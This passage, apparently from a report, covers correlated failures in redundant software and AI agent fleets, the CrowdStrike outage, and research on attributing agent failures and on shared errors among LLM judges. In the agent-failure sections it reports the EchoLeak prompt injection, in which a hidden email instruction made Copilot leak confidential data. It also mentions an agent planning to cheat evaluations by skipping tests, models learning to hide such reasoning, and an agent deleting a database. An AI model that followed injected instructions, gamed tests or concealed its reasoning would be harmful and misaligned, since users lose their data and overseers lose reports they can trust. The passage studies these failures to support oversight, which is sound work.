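The average miss rate is the same in each case, so testing the checks one at a time cannot tell the cases apart. The shop has to run both checks on the same wrong refunds and count how many both checks miss.

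Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they tried a distribution they considered reasonable, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Under that distribution, five programs voting together would fail about 100 times less often than one program. If the programs failed independently, the improvement would be more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, instead of the five needed under independence.

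Voting can even make errors more likely. Suppose 60% of programs fail on a particular input. A program picked at random is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three about 65%, and a majority of five about 68%. Similarly, if a shop asked several instances of one model how to read "my last order" and followed the majority, it would make more errors on any message that most instances misread.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

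John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished.

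The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 such tests.

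About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Shared education at one university doesn't seem to explain the common faults, since the preliminary analysis found each of them in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience in real-time systems also made several of these mistakes.

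Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem and from short programs, the longest about a thousand lines, written mostly by programmers with little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities predicts, not that it fails. Some of the method's supporters objected anyway, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli argued more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment could establish that versions fail independently.

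The question is practical again because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. The 27 students faced the same hard cases, but instances of one model also share their weights, so there is good reason to expect them to fail together more often. Researchers have begun to measure how much language models' errors overlap.

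Testing can further reduce the differences between versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 tests so that a shared set would not filter out the faults the programs had in common. A deployer who tunes an agent and its reviewer on the same examples risks leaving both with the same blind spots.

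### A thousand copies

The same reasoning applies to the agents themselves. Suppose the shop grows to run 1,000 instances, each handling one refund an hour and getting 1% wrong. The expected number of wrong refunds is ten an hour whether the instances err independently or all together, but the errors arrive in different patterns.

If the instances err independently, the number of wrong refunds per hour has a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most hours will have between four and sixteen wrong refunds, so a clerk who can correct thirty an hour will almost never fall behind.

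If the instances always err together, there are no wrong refunds in 99 hours out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining hour. This could happen if the order database occasionally returned dates in a format that every instance misread. The standard deviation is now about 99. The same clerk is idle nearly all the time, then overwhelmed when the errors occur. A manager who watched the fleet for two days would have about a 60% chance of seeing no errors.

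Real fleets presumably fall somewhere in between. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which all the copies share one outcome with some probability and otherwise err independently. If the shop's instances shared an outcome in one hour out of ten, the standard deviation would be about 32, ten times the figure for independent errors. All 1,000 refunds in an hour would go wrong about once every six weeks. A fairly weak correlation can therefore cause an occasional hour with very many errors, and testing instances individually could not reveal that correlation.

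### Finding a rare error

Copies also have the advantage that rare errors show up sooner. Suppose a defect affects one refund in 10,000. A clerk who handles forty refunds a day would encounter it about once a year. The shop's fleet would process an affected refund about every ten hours, and all the records are in one place.

A trial before release is less dependable. The chance that the defect appears at least once in 10,000 trial sessions is:

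1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A defect that causes an error in one session in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of 10,000 sessions, after which the fleet would produce two or three errors a day. A 95% chance of seeing the defect takes about 30,000 sessions. Knight and Leveson's acceptance tests had the same limit on a smaller scale. Their worst program failed on about one test in 100, and a program with that failure rate has roughly a one in seven chance of passing 200 random tests.

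Somebody must also notice the defect, and a refund to the wrong item can look ordinary. If reviewers recognise only one occurrence in ten, they have less than a 10% chance of catching the defect in a trial of 10,000 sessions. The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles real use. If no customer in the trial has two open orders, the agent can't confuse one order with the other, however long the trial runs.

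### Stopping the error

Once an error is loose at a steady rate, the harm before it stops is:

errors per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to stop)

Suppose a bad change to the system prompt makes a shop's AI agent issue 200 wrong refunds an hour. The staff take two hours to notice, an hour to agree on what to do and half an hour to restore the old prompt, by which time the agent has issued 700 wrong refunds. The hour of discussion adds as many wrong refunds as an hour of not noticing, so saving time by deciding in advance who may switch the agent off is as useful as saving the same amount of time through faster detection.

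A staged rollout reduces the error rate by releasing the change to a few instances first. If 1% of the fleet gets the new prompt and the staff react just as quickly, the shop makes seven wrong refunds instead of 700. But if the staff notice only once complaints pile up, and that takes 400 wrong refunds, the small group needs more than eight days to make that many, and the total falls only to 403. Staged rollouts therefore work best for errors that are obvious each time they happen, and some have let a defect through.

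### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The fault was in ordinary software, not an AI model, but the checks all missed it for the same reason, and CrowdStrike released the update to everyone at once.

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that runs on each customer's machine and looks for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a type of rule introduced in February 2024 defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless as long as a rule's last field contained a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, because the sensor then did not need to read the missing value.

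All twelve automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. So did the first rules that CrowdStrike released to customers, which caused no trouble. The validator, a separate program that checked new rules before release, was built on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. On 19 July, one of two new rules had a specific pattern in the last field. Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist.

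Ten thousand more tests with the wildcard would have found nothing, because none could have detected the fault. Yet CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the earlier successes among the reasons the company was confident enough to release the new rules, along with the tests from March and trust in the validator. In terms of the beta-factor model, CrowdStrike had several checks, but nearly all their failures to catch this fault had a common cause.

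CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. It did not do this for detection rules, and its own analysis concluded that it should have. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those devices and taken the same 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 machines would have been exposed.

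Central control let one routine update, meant to improve protection, reach millions of machines within minutes. It also let one reversal protect every machine that connected afterwards, but the reversal did little for machines that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that the repair was to start each of these in safe mode, a restricted way of running Windows, and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

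A developer who corrects a model's weights is in a similar position. The correction can reach every instance quickly, but it does not recover money that earlier instances paid out or restore files they deleted. It is also a new release that may have its own defect, and in an urgent incident the developer is strongly tempted to skip the release stages.

### When instances pass an error on

The errors discussed so far arise from something the instances share. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish these common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes the next. An error that spreads between instances is a kind of cascade, and its growth depends mainly on how many other instances each affected one passes it to.

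Suppose an instance writes its misreading of "last order" into a notes file. Twenty other instances read the note, and one in ten adopts the misreading and writes a similar note. Each affected instance then affects two more on average, so the number of newly affected instances doubles each round (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). After ten rounds the total would be 1,023, more than the whole fleet, although in practice growth slows as fewer unaffected instances remain.

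If each note reaches only eight readers, an affected instance affects 0.8 others on average. Each round of spread is then smaller than the last, and the expected total is five instances. An outbreak tends to die out when this average, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, is below one. A modest measure can therefore have a large effect. A clerk who catches only 60% of bad notes would reduce the original figure from 2 to 0.8. If the same clerk checked refunds for a common-cause error, they would prevent only 60% of the harm.

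Delay also does more harm when an error spreads. A steady common-cause error adds the same number of wrong refunds every hour. If a spreading error doubles every hour from a single instance, it affects 255 instances in eight hours and 511 in nine, so the last hour does about as much damage as all the earlier ones together. Early on, so few instances are affected that a monitor of the fleet's average error rate would probably miss the error.

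The two kinds of error can also combine. Shared blind spots raise the proportion of instances that adopt a bad note. If every instance reads one shared file at the start of each task, a bad note in that file can reach the whole fleet in one step. The error counts would then look much like those from a faulty update.

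## Experiments on finding the step that made an AI agent fail

A wrong refund may come from a faulty update, a bad note in a shared file or a misreading by one instance. To tell these apart, an investigator can read the records of the run or re-run part of it with one thing changed. Reading is common and takes less work, but language models that read the record of a failed run often blame the wrong step, and people do not always agree on the step at fault.

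### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. In the refund case, the ban on questions was a system factor because it applied to every conversation, and the agent's misreading was a cognitive error. Contextual factors are specific to a task or deployment. They include an unclear request (such as the customer's "last order"), a tool that is unavailable or has too much access, and a web page with false or malicious text. System and contextual factors produce the cognitive errors that most directly cause the harm.

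The classification gives an investigator hypotheses, and different records test different ones.

| Evidence | What it includes | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, reasoning text, tool calls, replies, timestamps, scaffold logs | All three kinds of cause |
| System documentation and access | Change logs, training methods, exact model version, settings, access to the model itself | System factors; the version, settings and access also allow a reconstruction |
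| Information about tools | Tool versions, permissions, stored data, error messages, and the tool's state before, during and after the run | Contextual factors |

Most of these records belong to the developer or the deployer, and they may not be kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if someone needs to investigate.

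Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

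The contextual factor was the malicious email, in an inbox that Copilot could read. The system factor was a scaffold that neither filtered out the email nor blocked the confidential output. The cognitive error is less certain, because the public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as foreign and followed it anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might help in the first case but would do little in the second. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the logged email, the prompts that the scaffold built from it, and Copilot's reasoning text and output. They would also need the change log to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

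### Re-running a failure with one step changed

A complete log shows the order of events, but an earlier event need not have caused a later one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the step that matters is the agent's earlier decision to refund the order.

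Counterfactual replay tests a suspect step by changing it. For the laptop refund, it would work like this:

1. Restore everything to its state just before the suspect step, including the conversation, the system prompt, the order database and the payment queue.
2. Replay the agent's original step, let the agent continue from there, and do this ten times. Count the wrong refunds.
3. Restore the same state, but replace the suspect step with a corrected one. For example, the agent now checks the delivery record before it decides which order the customer means. Let it continue from there, again ten times.
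4. Compare the two failure rates.

Suppose the agent refunds the laptop in 8 of the 10 unchanged runs and in 1 of the 10 corrected runs. If the correction made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 180 comparisons, so the step very probably mattered. The size of its effect is less clear, because with so few runs the true reduction in the refund rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 87 percentage points.

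One successful re-run after correcting a step is weak evidence that the correction made the difference, because an agent that fails eight times in ten would sometimes succeed without it. Investigators also need to re-run the agent unchanged, which is easy to skip because they already know that the original run failed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) call the unchanged re-run a placebo, and found that none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed reported one for the same step.

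**Randomness.** Shah notes that a hosted model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding and the way the provider groups requests. Tool results can vary too. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took 24 mid-run states from a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, restored exact copies of each, and compared what happened next with the original run. A fixed script replaced the AI model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

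When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. At a 20% failure rate, they differed in 20. The copies of each state always matched each other, so an investigator who compared only copies would have thought the restoration was perfect. The snapshots had not saved the position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed every difference. Even with the differences, the final grade was the same in all 24 states, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change the behaviour of a real model. A comparison between corrected and uncorrected runs can still be fair if both start from the same restored state, but it may not describe the run that did the harm.

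If the developer has replaced the model since the incident, the re-runs test the new model instead of the one that failed. Suppose the new version refunds the laptop in one run out of ten, whether or not the step is corrected. The investigator would see no effect and might rule out a step that was decisive for the old version. This is why Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to name the exact version and investigators of severe incidents to have access to that version in the same runtime environment.

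**Missing tool state.** The laptop has probably arrived by the time of the investigation. An agent that checks the current delivery record would then find both items delivered, and may refund the laptop despite the correction. Investigators also can't repeat a real payment twenty times, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes the later steps where it can and otherwise has a language model guess what would have happened.

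Another problem arises when an investigator corrects the agent's history but not the systems the agent changed. If the investigator removes the deletion from the Replit agent's conversation but leaves the database empty, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. The investigator must either start from before the deletion or restore the records as well. In ChainSWE, an experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the software, but 36.5% when they had to work with what earlier repairs had left behind. A late step can therefore look like the agent's mistake when it results from damage done much earlier.

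Shah's method returns the agent to a step and lets it choose again many times, so nobody has to invent a correction. But everything after that step also happens again. If the agent greets the customer and then misreads the message, redoing the greeting also gives it a second chance to read the message, so the greeting seems to have caused the failure. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome, which is more or less fixed after that.

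Few studies of agent failures restore a working mid-run state and let the same agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that did this, and the other found three. The coders also disagreed about how many papers changed an agent's history or state mid-run in any way, counting 22 and 13.

### How well models name the agent and the step

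In 2025 Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a set of failed runs by teams of AI agents. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and a model tries to identify both from the log. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes the Who&When logs as coming from 127 multi-agent systems, and *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Who&When contains 184 runs.

Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the right step. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve. If three agents take ten steps each, a random guess finds the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in thirty. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. A deployer would then know whose instructions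 to examine, but not which message the agent had misread.

Early attempts to identify the step that caused a failure had low accuracy. Shah puts the best step accuracy on Who&When at about 14%, while *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts of Who&When. *AgenTracer*, which trained a small model specifically for this task, reports a gain of up to 18.18% over much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these figures predate the models of 2026.

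Scores for naming the agents at fault can also overstate a model's ability. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested GPT-4.1 on Aegis, where several agents in one conversation may be at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, but a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in only 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule.

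Part of the difficulty is that many test sets show what each agent wrote but not what it read. TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), includes the agents' inputs and the surrounding context, and *TelemetrySuffBench* reports that using these full records brought gains of up to 76.5%. This supports fairly directly the complete activity logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend.

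Other test sets from 2025 classify mistakes by type. *CatchBench* describes AgentErrorBench as 200 expert-labelled failed runs from three existing sets of agent tasks, with a taxonomy organised around the parts of an agent. Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, from 150 runs. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Cemri and colleagues noticed that failures to verify work are also frequent in successful runs, so finding such a failure in a log is weak evidence that it caused the outcome. Cemri and colleagues also tried design changes, two of which improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. These improvements are evidence that the designs mattered, but they cannot confirm the label on any single run.

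Counts of causes can also mislead by reflecting how the cases were chosen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had reached the agent through a service's response. The benchmark's designers had placed the attack there in 84.6% of the tasks, so the figure mostly described the collection and gives little reason to guard service responses first. Real incident archives may have the same problem, since they aren't random samples.

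### Tests in which the cause is known

Human labels can be wrong, so later researchers created failures with known causes. The benchmark *Who&When Pro*, the successor to Who&When, starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, and inserts an error there. *ReCast* (2026) adds that the benchmark keeps a run only if the inserted error makes it fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs across 15 agent frameworks.

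Inserting an error into a run can leave traces. Xu and Gao examined 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent in the benchmark that plays text games. They trained a simple program to score the words of each step without access to the rest of the run, and it found the faulty step in all 311. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read whole runs, scored between 56% and 59%. An even simpler clue was that the agent's reasoning text stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of the runs.

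Xu and Gao then trained other models on the benchmark's labels. These models scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added relevant reasoning text after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test because models' scores on them are "nearly saturated". Such high scores may partly reflect how the benchmark was made, although Xu and Gao looked for clues in wording only in the two systems that record reasoning.

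Errors that agents make on their own seem harder to spot from wording alone than inserted errors. AFTraj, another dataset that Xu and Gao audited, has a test set with 108 inserted errors and 55 natural ones. Overall, GPT-4.1 and a program that reads only the current turn were each right 50.3% of the time. On the natural errors, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and the program 20.0%. Real incidents involve natural errors, so 54.5% is the better estimate of what a deployer could expect from GPT-4.1. However, 55 runs is a small sample, and the natural errors mostly came from different tasks than the inserted ones.

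Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether acting on it helps the agent succeed, so they don't need labels. In their simulated back office of an online retailer, agents handle compensation for late deliveries, product recalls and damage reports. A second model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step, and the original agent continues from there five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

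The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures that averaged 66 steps each. The ranking of the models means little, because no difference between any two was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A strong model's score fell by 17.1 points when the researchers made it always act at the last step, so its choice of step mattered.

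A gain of about 50 points from a single action is impressive, but the failures tested were favourable to the method. Canale and Soulis kept only runs where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. This would exclude rare failures, such as an agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 refunds. The agents were also small models, which may make simpler mistakes than the model diagnosing them.

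The same experiment compared explaining a failure with preventing one. A supervising model watched 87 runs, some of which would have succeeded without intervention, and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of five live supervisors, with a score 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A deployer therefore shouldn't choose a live monitor based on how well it writes post-incident reports.

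### Whether one decisive step exists

All these tests assume that there is a step to find, but they define it differently. In Who&When, it is the earliest step that, if corrected alone, would have turned failure into success. Shah looks for the latest step at which choosing again still helps. Canale and Soulis accept any step where a single new action makes the run succeed. For the laptop refund, the step could be the moment the agent misread the message under the first definition, the moment it chose the order number under the second, and any moment before the money went out under the third.

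Naagarajan and Streif used a stricter definition in a simulation of airline and retail customer service. They counted a step as decisive only if it changed the database so that the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They replayed 596 failures and found such a step in 66 of them, or 11%. The share was nearly 40% among airline failures and about 2% among retail failures.

In most of the other failures, the agent stopped too early or handed the customer to a human, and it could have corrected the problem at almost any later step. By convention, the labels in these cases mark the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. A rule that always picks the last step was therefore right in 67% to 96% of cases. The same rule did barely better than chance on the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step.

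The 11% would presumably be higher under a looser definition. A wrong refund that waits in a queue until midnight is reversible, so Naagarajan and Streif might not count it, even though correcting the misreading would have prevented it.

Sometimes two steps together cause a failure. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the laptop only if it misreads the message and also skips the delivery record, and that it makes each of these mistakes 30% of the time. In this run, it made both. If the investigator has the agent redo either step while keeping the other mistake in place, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. The drops for the two steps add up to 140 points, but redoing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, to 9%.

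Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages the gain from redoing each step when the other mistake stays in place (70 points) and when the agent redoes the other step too (21 points), which gives 45.5 points each. On a simulated process with this structure, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45. Shah tested the method only on simulations with a known answer, and the number of combinations grows quickly in a run with dozens of steps.

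There is some evidence, however, that people can agree on which step to blame, at least when the run is short. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.91 for customer service runs and 0.67 for coding runs, which were about four times as long. But they may agree because they follow the same rule for assigning blame, and only replaying the run with that step corrected could show whether the correction would have saved it.

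In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark every step that contributed to a failure rather than a single step. That list is probably more useful for deciding where to put checks, and compiling it doesn't require settling the dispute over root causes.

### Reasoning text as evidence of cause

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text is often the most informative part of a log because it may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code.

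They also caution that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer, as Turpin and colleagues found in 2023. They add that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025. The value of reasoning text as evidence therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which an outside investigator can learn only from the developer's documentation.

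Models that diagnose failures rely heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the ALFAgent runs, the accuracy of the three untrained judges fell by 42 to 46 points. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step made almost no difference to the two judges they tested, so these judges probably respond to its content more than its wording. These results show that the reasoning helps to locate an error, but not that it is faithful. The benchmark creates errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the agent then tends to write the mistaken idea down. An agent that acts wrongly after harmless-looking reasoning could mislead the same judges.

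The absence of doubt in the text is weak evidence too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues (2026) moved wrong claims, word for word, between the model's own reasoning and other places, such as a user's message or a tool's output. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims was 23 to 93 points higher when the claims appeared outside their own reasoning. A model that repeats a mistake in its own reasoning may therefore recognise the same mistake elsewhere, so a reviewer that sees the claim as someone else's might catch it.

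Replay can test reasoning as well as actions. Suppose the shop's agent wrote, "The customer's last order is the laptop." The investigator restores the state at that point, changes "laptop" to "kettle", and runs the agent from there many times. If it still refunds the laptop just as often, the sentence had little effect on the refund. If the wrong refunds mostly stop, the sentence influenced them, but the investigator still has to find out why the agent wrote it. Running the agent again without the manager's ban on questions would test one likely reason.

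## Experiments on errors that models share or pass on

Once a shop knows which step led to a wrong refund, it can add a check there. The cheapest check is often a second AI model or a second copy of the first. In experiments, a copy caught between about 4% and 64% of errors, depending on the task and on how thoroughly the first copy had already checked its work. A different model tends to catch more if it is at least as capable as the first, but the gain is often modest because models from different companies share many of their errors.

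### The idea of monoculture

Farmers who plant a single variety risk losing the whole crop to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Kleinberg and Raghavan, applied this idea to employers who all rank applicants with the same algorithm. A sudden fault in the algorithm would affect every employer at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of hiring even without such a fault, and even if the algorithm judges each applicant more accurately than the employers would. Employers who share an algorithm all underrate the same good applicants.

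*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will more often reject the same people. Experiments supported this for shared training data. Results for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed and depended heavily on the adaptation method.

Others think the danger is smaller. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can be at least as accurate as many separate ones if it pools several independent estimates. In its comparisons, a pooled system made the best choices, separate systems did almost as well, and a single shared algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the loss is bounded in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk there is not grave. Much of this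 dispute depends on how many independent judgements a group of models really contains, which researchers can measure.

### How many errors models share

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

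Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On the first leaderboard, a shared company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by more than 13. On the second leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy raised agreement by only about 5 points, slightly less than a shared company or a shared architecture did.

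Random choice is an imperfect baseline, however. One wrong option may look more plausible than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Both effects could account for part of the 60%, and a faulty key could also explain some of the link with accuracy.

Another measure, error consistency, uses all the questions. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with the rate that their accuracy alone would produce:

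error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each judge 90% of refunds correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of refunds and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Those nine extra points of agreement raise the share of refunds that both reviewers get wrong from 1% to 5.5%.

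In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to every option. They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

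Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. They couldn't establish that similarity causes the judges' bias, because that would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

Models from 2026 show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, when one of these models is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, so checking with a second model would catch only about four in ten of the first model's errors on this task.

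Correlation also reduces what a panel of judges is worth. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as this number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models had a correlation of 0.56, so their votes were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent votes. Hossain and colleagues compared this panel with others on two sets of answer pairs, RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF.

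| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent votes (RewardBench) | Majority correct (RewardBench) | Majority correct (PKU-SafeRLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| The six large and five small models | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

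On RewardBench, the mixed panel had the most independent votes but was less accurate than the three strongest models, because the small models were much worse at the task. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the large models had only a slight advantage, and the mixed panel did best. Diversity therefore seems to help when the extra judges are nearly as good as the others, and can reduce accuracy when they are much weaker.

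*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss among nine slightly older models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models' votes were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. In one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, but if their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel beat its best single member on only one of three datasets, by 0.2 points. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but human annotators' votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

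### Correcting one's own errors

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these two causes by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The simplest error was the claim that one plus one is three. Tsui then let the model continue and checked whether it reached the right answer.

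The "blind spot" is the proportion of successful corrections that are lost when the error is the model's own. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special reasoning training. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 out of 100 errors from a user would correct only about 28 if the same errors appeared in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models mostly had the necessary knowledge. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show writers correcting their own mistakes. Training data for reasoning models contains many more such corrections.

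These errors came from the experimenter, however. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the models as someone else's work. The models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Hiding an answer's origin from a reviewing copy of the model may therefore help somewhat, but the copy is likely to miss most of the errors the agent missed.

A fresh session is one way to hide the origin of work, because the reviewer sees the work but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that this improved reviews. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), by the same author, reanalysed the data without one run of uncertain origin, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms,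 so it is uncertain whether a clean context alone remedies shared errors.

### Reviews by copies and by other models

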